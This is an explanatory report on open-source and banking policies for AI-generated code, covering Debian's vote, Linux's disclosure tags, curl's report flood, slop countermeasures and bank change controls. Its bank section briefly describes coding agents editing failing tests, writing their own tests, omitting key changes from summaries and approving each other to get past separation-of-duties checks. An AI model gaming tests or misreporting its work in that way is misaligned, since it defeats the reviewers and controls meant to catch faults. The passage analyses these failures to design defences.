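Gentoo's 2024 policy, quoted in the forum thread *Gentoo AI Policy* (2025), describes language models as good at producing plausible but meaningless content. As a general claim about code, this no longer fits the evidence on merges and reverts, though it may still be true of specialized work. Supporters of a ban in Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, warned that a model would mix packaging conventions from different decades and that a newcomer wouldn't know how to fix the result.

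Better AI output also makes it harder to tell whether a patch's author understood it. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) lists this first among the problems that led to new rules for the Rust programming language's main repository. Reviewers can see warning signs in a clumsy AI-generated patch, but when the patch is polished they have to investigate whether anyone has reasoned through it, and many projects already have too much to review.

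Maydell raised a similar concern about documentation, which ideally records what the developers meant the code to do. A model asked to document the faulty painkiller function might write that the pump allows four doses per clock hour, instead of the intended four in any 60 minutes. Because that description would match the code, a later reviewer would lose a chance to notice the mistake.

But these concerns don't clearly require a ban. A project can demand that contributors explain their patches and reject patches they can't explain, as Linux does. This takes reviewers more time than refusing AI-generated code outright, at least when contributors admit to using AI.

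### Ethical objections

Other objections concern the companies that make the models. In a February email, *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), one Debian developer wrote that these companies behave unethically and are trying to make everyone else complicit. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), supporters of a ban accused AI companies of collecting training data without regard for licenses, and of overloading Debian's public websites with automated requests until parts of them became unreachable. Another group called the climate damage from AI a "deal-breaker".

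One reply is that a volunteer project's refusal will hardly affect AI companies' training or energy use. The climate group had heard a similar argument, that other activities are worse, and answered that other people's irresponsibility is a reason to do more. People who object to taking part in something harmful will still object when their own share is small.

Improvements in coding ability don't resolve these objections, but cleaner energy or licensed training data could resolve some of them. The objections also don't help a hospital or a bank judge whether the code is safe, so a company could reject all of them and still have good reasons for a ban.

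### Flaws that stay unfixed

A ban on AI-generated code can also keep out fixes. Corbet reports that Kees Cook, a Linux developer who works on security, opposed any ban in the kernel, calling it "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable".

QEMU's ban on AI-generated code can make it harder to fix bugs that AI finds. Cloud companies use QEMU to keep customers' virtual machines apart, so a flaw may let one customer attack others. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a sharp rise in bug reports from around March 2026, as models became better at finding security problems. The project accepts AI-assisted reports, and Bennée encourages people who automate their bug hunting to propose a patch too. But the ban requires a person to write that patch, even if the model that found the flaw could fix it in three lines. Bonzini's exception for small bug fixes would have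 removed this obstacle.

Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues are in poorly maintained parts of the code, where Bennée expects nobody to look at them. An AI-generated fix would probably wait for a reviewer there too, so accepting such fixes might not have helped as much as one would hope. Many of those parts emulate unusual old machines, and they matter less to a cloud company than the code that keeps its customers separate from one another.

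AI bans can also get the blame for excluding code that a project would have rejected anyway. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, modified Zig's compiler so that Bun compiled four times as fast. They said that, because of Zig's AI ban, they didn't plan to offer the change to the project. But Willison (2026) notes that a Zig core contributor gave separate technical reasons for rejecting it.

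### Why Debian didn't ban it

Debian's developers heard all of these arguments and chose differently. A discussion in 2024 ended without a policy, according to Debian's summary. In August 2026 the project voted on eight proposals, ranging from a total ban to permission with conditions. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) records votes from 425 of the 1,045 eligible developers. Voters ranked the options, and the winner had to beat every other option in a head-to-head count.

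| Proposal | Against "none of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, written into Debian's Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Reject AI as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| "Debian is created by humans" (no AI output in direct contributions) | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Allow with conditions, including disclosure | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| "Responsible Use of Generative AI" (winner) | 281–126 | |

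The total ban needed three votes in favor for every one against, because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of principles. It fell well short of even a simple majority. A narrower ban, "Debian is created by humans", would have refused AI output but let contributors use AI for research and analysis. A narrow majority preferred it to doing nothing, but voters preferred an option that permitted AI output.

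The proposals suggest some reasons for the result, though the ballot doesn't record why people voted as they did. One called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable". The winning text cites the time AI tools can save volunteers, and relies on contributors to take responsibility for their work, as they always have.

Debian also has less to gain from a ban than QEMU or Zig. It mostly packages software that other projects write, and even the proposed total ban exempted that software. Under that ban, Debian would have refused AI-generated code in its own packaging scripts but still shipped it in the Linux kernel.

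Under the adopted policy, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit. The project encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. They may not give confidential material, such as unpublished security flaws, to outside AI services without permission.

Debian's policy takes no position on whether a model's output is copyrightable or derives from other people's work, but it tells contributors to avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify". Contributors could read that instruction as ruling out most AI-generated code or almost none, depending on how cautious they are. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, notes the tension between the policy and Debian's rule that everything in its archive must have a clear license.

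## What conditions do projects set when they permit AI-generated code?

Debian's conditions are fairly typical. Most projects with a written AI policy allow AI-generated code if a person understands it, and about half also ask contributors to disclose AI use. Projects agree much less about where contributors should disclose it and what the disclosure is for, and the Linux developers changed their answer twice in 2026.

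### What written policies ask for

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, surveyed projects' AI policies in September. They took the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, excluding copies of other projects and any with fewer than 100 commits or no activity in 2026. They searched contribution guidelines, dedicated AI policy files and the configuration files that coding agents read, and found policies in 245 repositories. They added 36 from well-known projects and organizations, including Linux, for a total of 281. Each author classified a third of the policies, and two authors who separately classified a sample of 30 agreed 90% of the time.

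| What the policy does | Policies | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits AI in code | 214 | 76.2% |
| Encourages AI in code | 20 | 7.1% |
| Forbids AI in code | 42 | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 137 | 48.8% |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 78 | 27.8% |

Of the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code. Under those that require a high level of involvement, contributors must do things like review, test and explain the code. Only nine policies require less, and one project, gemini-voyager, tells contributors that they don't need to fully understand every line.

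Nearly twice as many policies forbid AI in conversation as forbid it in code. This makes sense if reviewers ask questions partly to find out whether the contributor understands the patch.

These are shares of policies, not of projects. Only about one popular project in ten has put its permission in writing.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, found 118 policies in the top 1,000 repositories. Of those, 78% allowed AI, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human in the loop. A five-point rise between samples of this size could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that projects are becoming more permissive. The categories also changed, since the first study counted policies that "discourage" AI and the second counted those that forbid it. The first study's negative group included Mastodon's policy, which said the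 project did "not encourage" AI-assisted work but didn't ban it.

Yang, He and Zhou of Peking University read the rules and discussions of 67 prominent projects and found three approaches. Some projects prohibit AI-generated code. Others permit it within stated limits and hold a person responsible for it. The rest apply their usual quality standards and have little reason to write an AI policy, so a count of written policies easily misses them.

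### Popular projects and critical ones

Both research groups chose well-known projects. Developers tend to star tools they use directly or find exciting, and seldom the compression library or device driver several layers below. The repositories with policies in the September survey had a median of about 27,200 stars and 328 contributors. By contrast, the compression library xz, which most Linux systems include, had essentially one maintainer in 2024, when an attacker got a backdoor into it.

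Python, TypeScript and Rust were the most common languages among the surveyed projects with policies. C, despite its importance in operating systems, wasn't in the top five. Some critical projects also take contributions outside GitHub, or keep their rules in files whose names the survey didn't search for. The Linux policy, for example, is in `coding-assistants.rst`, so Linux had to be added by hand.

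It's hard to say which way this skews the results. Popular projects receive the most unwanted submissions and so have the most reason to write a policy, which suggests that a typical critical component has no AI rule. But several of the best-known bans are from projects close to the operating system, such as NetBSD and QEMU. A manufacturer that depends on 300 components can't use the 83.3% figure to estimate how many of them accept AI-generated code.

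### How the Linux rule took shape

In July 2025, Gilbert, in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed a tag so reviewers would know when a tool had helped write a patch. In the draft, he deliberately took no position on whether such tools were a good idea or exactly how much help contributors should disclose. The next month, Levin, in *[PATCH v2 1/2] README*, proposed an Assisted-by line with details of the AI agent.

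Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters it, doubted that AI needed its own rule. In November he wrote that the rule "should not aim to treat AI as anything special at all". Kernel developers had used automatic editing tools for years, and he wanted contributors to disclose any tool that had helped them and explain how they used it.

Linux kernel maintainers reached a consensus at their 2025 summit, and Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, turned it into a separate document on AI in December. Torvalds merged it on February 10, 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. Under the document, AI-assisted work is subject to the kernel's normal process and license, AI agents may not sign off, and contributors should add an Assisted-by line naming the agent and model version. The document's example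 is `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, where the last two words are conventional code-analysis tools.

The model names lasted about five months. On July 1, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* called them "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and proposed the plain line `Assisted-by: LLM`. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model. If a court ruled against a model over copyright, or a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, developers could find the commits it might have affected. He wouldn't guess whether either search would ever prove useful. The shorter line made both impossible because it no longer named the model.

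Other developers wanted to go further, and Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement altogether, arguing that the data was unreliable and nobody had explained what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected that he already found the tag useful for many patches. Two maintainers said they used the information to decide how to review a patch, though one added that any readable note would do. Another developer asked how much AI help should require the tag. A patch generated with a single prompt would carry the same tag as one the submitter had reviewed carefully.

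At their next summit, in Prague on October 8, maintainers agreed to drop the AI disclosure tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag by then, and that developers believed AI use was much wider. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported the removal. When another developer argued that clear expectations about AI still mattered even if some people ignored them, Torvalds dismissed "don't use AI for X" as an idiotic concept. He wanted developers to understand what they were doing and to use whatever tools they liked.

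Saved copies of the document show roughly when each change took effect:

| Copy | Line recording AI use | Steps for AI-found bugs |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Agent name and model version | None |
| August 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM` | Nine |
| November 5, 2026 | None | Nine, without the tag |

The Prague decision was still an unmerged patch on October 16, so the tag disappeared from the document in the three weeks after that.

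Linux maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a summit report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They want the explanation in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches, and not in the permanent history. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the change.

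The developers have therefore kept disclosure to help reviewers but given it up as a long-term record. The LPAR blog objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. That is a loss for anyone investigating a failure years later, although a missing tag never showed that a person had written the code. The blog also predicts that companies will be able to make Linux proprietary, because US copyright doesn't cover AI output and nobody will know which parts are AI-generated. This seems exaggerated, because a company would have to replace all of Linux's human-written code, which spans decades, to escape the license.

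The Linux kernel documentation sets out nine steps for AI-found bugs, which developers added between July and August and which are stricter than the rest of the document. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix, and state plainly anything it couldn't build or check. The fix "is not optional", and the stated reason is that an assistant able to find a bug can almost always fix it. The assistant must never send anything itself. QEMU, by contrast, accepts AI-assisted bug reports but refuses AI-generated fixes.

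### A driver fix from draft to sign-off

Suppose the driver for a network card reserves a buffer in memory and then tries to start the card. If the card fails to start, the driver gives up without releasing the buffer, so every failed attempt wastes some memory. A developer, Maria, asks a model for a fix and gets this, where a plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign a deleted one:

```diff
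 	err = acme_start_card(priv);
-	if (err)
-		return err;
+	if (err) {
+		kfree(priv->rx_buf);
+		return err;
+	}
```

The call to `kfree` releases the buffer. The code compiles, and when Maria makes the card fail a thousand times, memory use stays flat.

She still has to review the change, so she reads the code around it and finds that another function, which runs when someone unloads the driver, also releases `priv->rx_buf`. After a failed start, the driver would now release the same buffer twice, which can corrupt the kernel's memory and is much worse than the original leak. She adds `priv->rx_buf = NULL;` after the `kfree` call, because releasing a null pointer does nothing. Then she repeats the test and unloads the driver at the end.

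Licensing is easy here, since nobody is likely to claim these few ordinary lines. She couldn't be nearly as confident about a 600-line driver.

She then writes the message that goes with the patch:

```text
acme_net: free receive buffer if the card fails to start

acme_open() does not free the receive buffer when the card fails
to start, so repeated attempts leak memory. Free the buffer, and
clear the pointer so that acme_remove() does not free it again.

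Fixes: 4be1d07c92aa ("acme_net: add receive path")
Signed-off-by: Maria Keller <maria@example.org>
---
An LLM wrote the kfree() call. I added the NULL assignment and
tested 1,000 failed starts, then unloaded the driver.
```

Maria has to add the Signed-off-by line herself, even if a coding agent prepared everything else. The note about AI goes below the three dashes, and the software that applies the patch discards everything there, so reviewers see the note but the kernel's history doesn't include it. The note can still be found in the mailing list's public archive. In March she would have put an Assisted-by line with the model's name above the dashes, and in August the same line with only "LLM".

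### LLVM's version

LLVM is the set of compiler components behind Apple's developer tools, the Rust language and much else. A fault in a compiler can introduce faults into every program built with it. In January 2026, LLVM adopted a "human in the loop" policy. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review all the output before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable.

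LLVM asks contributors to label work that contains a substantial amount of generated content. The label can go in the pull request or the commit message, and LLVM suggests an Assisted-by line. According to the policy, the label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM are generated. Linux developers argued for most of a year before reaching nearly the same position.

LLVM is stricter in two ways. It bars agents that act in its public spaces without a person's approval, such as a bot that posts reviews. It also forbids people from using AI on "good first issues", the easy tasks set aside for newcomers to learn on. The second rule applies Zig's argument about training future contributors to the tasks where that argument is strongest, and leaves the rest of the project open to AI.

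### Incompatible labels

Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" line with the AI product's name to every commit they make. Whether that line is welcome depends on the project:

- Apache Kafka, which companies use to move data between systems, asks for a Co-Authored-By, Generated-by or similar line in the commit message.
- The file-sharing platform Nextcloud wants a statement in the pull request and an Assisted-by line in each affected commit.
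- Requests, a Python library for communicating with websites, allows AI-assisted work but tells contributors to remove any AI co-author lines.
- Kubernetes, which runs software across large groups of servers, requires disclosure but forbids both co-author and Assisted-by lines for AI, according to a report quoted in the kernel developers' discussion.
- ClickHouse, a database, doesn't require disclosure and compares AI to a keyboard.

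Kafka and Requests both permit AI-generated code, but a developer who follows Kafka's rule in Requests breaks the rules there. There is a reason for each position. A commit line is easy to search for, but listing a product as co-author gives it free publicity and may suggest that the developer shares responsibility with a tool that can't bear any.

The thresholds for disclosure are no clearer. Hora and Robbes found policies that require disclosure only when AI use is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", without defining the word. Maria could reasonably decide that one `kfree` call doesn't meet any of these thresholds.

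The differences also limit what a company can learn about the code it uses. Of the 105 places for disclosure that Hora and colleagues found in policies, 68 were pull request descriptions and only 28 were commit messages. Commit messages are part of a project's history, but a pull request description stays on GitHub unless someone copies it into the commit. A manufacturer that searched its components' histories for AI labels would find them in Kafka but not in Kubernetes, even though Kubernetes contributors may have disclosed just as much. Disclosures that followed the policies fully would still leave out a lot. Of 122 requirements about what to disclose, 40 were for the agent's name, nine were for the model version, and only one was for the AI-generated code itself.

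### What a volunteer can be held to

If labels are this unreliable, projects depend heavily on a person's promise to take responsibility. Suppose Maria had missed the second release of the buffer, and the fault later crashed a hospital's patient monitors. The Linux license disclaims both warranty and liability, so the hospital would have little chance of recovering damages from her. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for digital products, doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for.

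A contributor's sign-off wouldn't change her legal risk much, because it covers only her right to submit the code. If the model had copied someone's work, the copyright owner could try to sue her whether or not she had signed, though a company that ships the code would be a more attractive target. A sign-off she knew to be false would hurt her defense.

Maintainers can penalize a contributor for a bad change by reverting it, asking the contributor to fix it, or refusing future patches. In 2021, after University of Minnesota researchers had submitted deliberately flawed patches as an experiment, Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the whole university, and developers re-reviewed its earlier ones. This kind of penalty works on people who want to keep contributing, especially the many kernel developers whose employers pay them for the work and could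 take them off it. It is much weaker against someone with a new account and no reputation, who loses almost nothing by being banned.

The rule is more useful before the merge. A maintainer can ask Maria why she cleared the pointer and reject the patch if she can't answer. The promise may also have led her to read the function that unloads the driver, though nobody else can tell whether she did.

Even a very capable author who takes the promise seriously can miss things. In October Torvalds posted ten patches to speed up reading when many processors use the same file. Claude Code had written the implementation and the tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. He had already accepted responsibility for the code when, according to a report relayed by Slashdot, reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. They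 also raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory, and Torvalds handed further development to another developer. The episode is weak evidence against the model, because people had tried to solve the same problem for years without complete success.

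## How do projects cope with the volume of AI-generated submissions?

The people who reviewed Torvalds's ten patches knew the author well. Most projects also get submissions from strangers. Language models have made these much easier to write, but reading them takes about as long as before.

In this invented example, a project used to receive 8 submissions a week, half of them worth merging, and each took an hour to review. It now receives 40 a week, and only a tenth are worth merging. The last column shows what would happen if half of the 40 were worth merging.

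| Invented project, per week | Before | Now | Now, with better submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Worth merging | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Hours of review | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Hours per useful change | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The project still gets its four useful changes, but review now takes 40 hours a week instead of one day. Even if better submissions made that time worthwhile, the maintainers would still have to find it.

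GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests on the site in January 2023 and over 90 million a month by mid-2026. That count leaves out rejected changes and presumably includes many changes people made to their own projects, so it doesn't measure how many maintainers are overloaded, and the projects' own accounts are more useful.

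### The end of curl's bounty

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. curl's trouble came from bug reports, not from AI-generated code. People were using AI to look for security flaws, and the maintainers who checked their reports had less time for everything else, including reviewing code.

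In April 2019, curl began offering a cash bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities, and it paid out over $100,000 for 87 of them. More than 15% of reports in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about a fifth of that year's submissions were what maintainers call AI slop, low-quality output that nobody has properly checked. The team received about two reports a week, so it got a real vulnerability roughly once every ten weeks.

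Before curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on January 31, 2026, Stenberg tried milder remedies. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but LWN, a Linux news site, reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little.

Stenberg suspected that bounty payments explained much of the increase in submissions. His own comparison doesn't support this very well, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase.

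### Better reports, and more of them

Curl received fewer security reports after its bug bounty ended, but in March the number rose above its earlier level and the reports were much better. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). More of the remaining reports than before identified ordinary bugs. The rate later passed one report a day. If the April share still held, the team was receiving about one report of a real vulnerability a week.

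Ending the bounty removed a reason to invent flaws, but better models are probably the main cause. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and those projects can't all have just ended a bounty. The kernel response is weak evidence because it came without figures, but it fits the kernel's new instructions for AI-found bugs and the surge QEMU saw from around March.

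Real reports also create more work than false ones. The team has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. By early summer the maintainers were exhausted. Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would refuse all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, except from customers with paid support contracts. He later wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No company bought a support contract to get around it, and he didn't yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of it.

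The reports kept coming, and curl's October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One was among the worst in curl for a long time, because a malicious server could, in rare conditions, run its own code on the user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's AI scanner. Later that month, curl began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. This also lets attackers read about those flaws sooner, which Stenberg accepts because he sees no other way to keep up.

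In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the team made of them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 weren't bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, a much higher share than in 2025. But the reports were long-winded, and most described problems that no user had encountered. Some included AI-generated patches, a few of which were almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Stenberg may withdraw curl from the scanning program if the findings remain this trivial.

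A HAProxy developer wrote in reply to Stenberg's April post that projects were mostly clearing a backlog, including bugs more than ten years old, and could expect fewer reports later. This may be right, but in October Stenberg still expected no decline for months.

### The 19,000-line pull request

The dispute at Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, was over a virtual file system that Matteo Collina, an experienced contributor, built with Claude Code and submitted. The system lets a program load files from memory as if they were on disk. The dispute had little to do with low-quality AI-generated code. In his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, Collina wrote that AI did the repetitive parts, such as tests and documentation, while he designed the system and checked every line. He added that he would never have found the time without AI.

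Fedor Indutny, a fellow contributor and former member of the project's steering committee, objected that Collina might not be able to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin for such code. On March 18, 2026, Indutny started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, asking the committee to vote against AI-assisted development and to refuse AI-generated rewrites of a core that people had written by hand over many years. The petition received more than 80 public signatures and 58 anonymous ones, according to BestHub.

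The size of the change matters even if Collina's account is entirely accurate. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one other person would need about 63 hours to read 19,000 lines. The heise online article *Should AI implement core features in critical software?* reports that the pull request had over 21,000 lines, which would take about 70 hours at the same rate.

Under the draft of Node.js' *AI use policy and guidelines*, contributors must understand and take responsibility for every change, and maintainers will probably close AI-generated work that its author hasn't tested and verified. Collina's pull request would apparently pass, but the draft's core rule concerns the author's understanding and wouldn't shorten the reviewer's 63 hours.

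### Ghostty's list of trusted people

Ghostty is a terminal, a program for typing commands to a computer. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, uses AI to build it, and at first he asked contributors only to disclose their own AI use. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that the disclosures confirmed his suspicion that AI use was already routine. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to name the tool, say how much of the work it did, and be able to explain their changes without its help.

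Disclosure lets a maintainer see which submissions involved AI, but someone still has to read them. In February 2026 Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that checks the person before anyone looks at the code. Under its rules, which Willison quotes in *Vouch* (2026), people can't contribute until someone vouches for them, and a project can "denounce" very bad contributors to block them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Ghostty's denouncement list is public, and anyone who submits obvious slop can end up on it.

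Projects can also combine their lists so that someone trusted in one is already known in another, as It's FOSS explains in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This would save a lot of repeated checking, but it would also spread mistakes. If one maintainer unfairly denounced a newcomer, several other projects could shut that person out too.

Suppose the invented project uses a gate like this and asks for a short description before any code. If each description takes five minutes to read, forty take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the maintainers then invite eight people to submit code, including the four with good changes, reviewing it takes another 8 hours. The week's total falls from 40 hours to a little over 11. This saving depends on the maintainers recognizing the four good changes from short descriptions, which a model can also write.

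### Ten countermeasures

Most projects with an AI policy haven't gone as far as Ghostty. In their September survey of 281 policies, Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against slop, which fall into ten categories. The percentages are shares of those 188 countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% | rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
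| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | OBS Studio may ban people for low-effort AI submissions |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Zed refuses their contributions |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% | Mypy closes newcomers' mostly AI-generated work |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% | Docusaurus wants large changes agreed first |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% | llama.cpp tells agents to drop it from their target list |
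| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% | Vitest marks some "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a person responds |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | Kilo Code allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | PocketBase accepts them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% | Ghostty |

Closing and banning make up more than two-thirds of the 188 measures, and both happen after a submission has arrived. They save time when a maintainer can recognize slop at a glance, but much less when the code looks good and the fault takes an hour to find, which is becoming the more common case as models improve. Only 21 of the measures limit who may submit or how much, or require permission first.

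The rules for agents rely on cooperation. An agent that reads llama.cpp's file may follow the instruction in it, but the agent's owner can tell it to ignore the file. The survey covers only what maintainers wrote down, so it can't show which measures work in practice.

### GitHub's controls

GitHub has built several of these measures into its platform. In February 2026 it let projects turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators, people with permission to change the repository directly (GitHub, 2026). In June it let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and exempt people they trust. Drafts don't count toward the cap, but pull requests opened by a person's AI agent do. Later that month GitHub let projects restrict issues, including bug reports, to collaborators as well, and in August it extended the cap to whole organizations, according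 to its *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026). Administrators can now also archive a spam pull request, which hides it from everyone else, according to the newsletter Main Branch.

A per-person cap shortens the queue only if some people send more submissions than it allows. A limit of two would cut the invented project's queue from 40 to ten if five people had sent eight each, but it would change nothing if 40 people had sent one each. The cap also doesn't stop someone who sends a single pull request to each of several hundred projects, though GitHub says it is exploring ways to close this gap. Maintainers of the package manager Homebrew and the agent project AutoGPT praise the cap in GitHub's announcement, but GitHub chose the quotations and gives no before-and-after figures.

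### Honest newcomers and trusted accounts

Many of these measures most affect people with no track record. Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open-source programs, acknowledges in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. GitHub plans to automatically exempt people from a cap if they have an older account, belong to the organization or have already had a pull request merged in the project, but a student making her first contribution may meet none of these conditions.

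Some measures burden good new contributors less than others. A cap of two or three submissions hardly affects someone with one patch, and asking contributors to discuss a large change first may save them from wasting a weekend. A collaborators-only rule shuts newcomers out unless somebody notices their work elsewhere. If Zig's reasoning about investing in people is right, the project then loses years of future help, and a count of review hours won't include that loss. Nobody seems to have measured how many good contributors these rules turn away.

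A contributor's good record doesn't make their code safe either. In 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to XZ Utils, the package that contains the xz compression library. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. He eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the next month after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that companies run.

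There is no sign that AI played a part in the xz backdoor. But Jia Tan, the contributor who planted it, would have passed nearly every check described here, because he had an old account, a long list of merged changes and a maintainer willing to vouch for him. The pressure on the original maintainer to share control worked partly because he was overloaded and had said so. A flood of submissions overloads more maintainers, and an attacker could now use a model to write the two years of helpful patches.

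## What rules govern AI-generated code in banks and payment systems?

Banks try to prevent any one person from both writing code and releasing it, as Jia Tan did with the xz backdoor. Someone else has to approve a developer's change, however much the bank trusts her, and often a third person installs it.

The main financial rules in the US, the UK and the EU don't ban AI-generated code, and mostly govern it through general controls on software changes. Those controls depend on different people doing different jobs. Coding agents weaken this separation because one person can run several agents that look like several colleagues.

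### How a bank changes its software

Suppose a bank's program sends payments to a network that moves money between banks. Sometimes no reply comes back and the payment fails. Priya, a developer, asks a coding agent to make the program try up to three times, and it writes this:

```python
def send(payment):
    for attempt in range(3):
        reply = network.send(new_id(), payment)
        if reply:
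            return reply
    raise PaymentFailed(payment)
```

This works if the network never received the first message. But if the network moved the money and only its reply got lost, the program sends the payment again under a new ID. The network treats it as a separate payment, and the customer pays twice. Creating the ID once, before the loop, fixes this because the network can then detect the repeat.

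A typical bank has six controls that might catch the mistake or limit the damage:

- **Separation of duties.** Priya can write the change, but she can't approve it or install it.
- **Approval.** Someone responsible for the payment system agrees to the change, and a risky one may go to a committee.
- **Testing.** The bank runs the new version on a copy of the system that moves no real money.
- **A change record.** It shows the reason for the change, who wrote, tested and approved it, and when it went live.
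- **A way back.** The team plans how to restore the old version before installing the new one.
- **Later audit.** People outside the development team pick some past changes and check that the records match what happened.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 after a technician missed one of eight servers while installing new code. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, no second person had checked the installation. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse because those servers also began running the obsolete function that was sending the unwanted orders.

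### Where a coding agent can break the controls

| Control | How it can fail | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Priya's agent writes the change, and Priya or her second agent approves it | Link every agent to a person, and bar that person and all her agents from approving |
| Approval | The manager reads only the agent's summary, which leaves out the new IDs | Make the approver read the code itself if it moves money |
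| Testing | The agent writes the tests too, or edits one that fails | Give another team the tests and block the agent from changing them |
| Change record | The agent uses Priya's login, so the log can't tell them apart | Give the agent its own identity and save its instructions and actions |
| A way back | Agents install so many changes that nobody knows which one to undo | Install fewer at a time and rehearse the return |
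| Later audit | Auditors check the same number of changes as before, out of far more | Pick more of the changes that agents made |

Approval software checks accounts, so it may not detect when one person is behind several of them. Suppose a bank requires two approvals, neither from the author. If a coding agent has its own account, the developer who asked it for a change can approve that change, and a reviewing agent that she set up can add the second approval. The system then shows an author and two approvers, even though only one person took part and she may not have read the code. When GitHub launched its own coding agent in 2025, it addressed part of this problem by preventing the person who asks for a pull request from approving it.

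Using a different company's model as the reviewer might catch more mistakes, but it wouldn't stop fraud, because Priya could still instruct both agents. Separation of duties is also meant to protect the bank if she is dishonest. The reviewing agent would be much more useful if another department ran it and she couldn't change its instructions.

Testing may not catch the duplicate payment either. An obvious test simulates a first request that is lost and a second that gets a reply, and the faulty code passes. To catch the fault, the tester has to think of simulating a first request that goes through but whose reply is lost.

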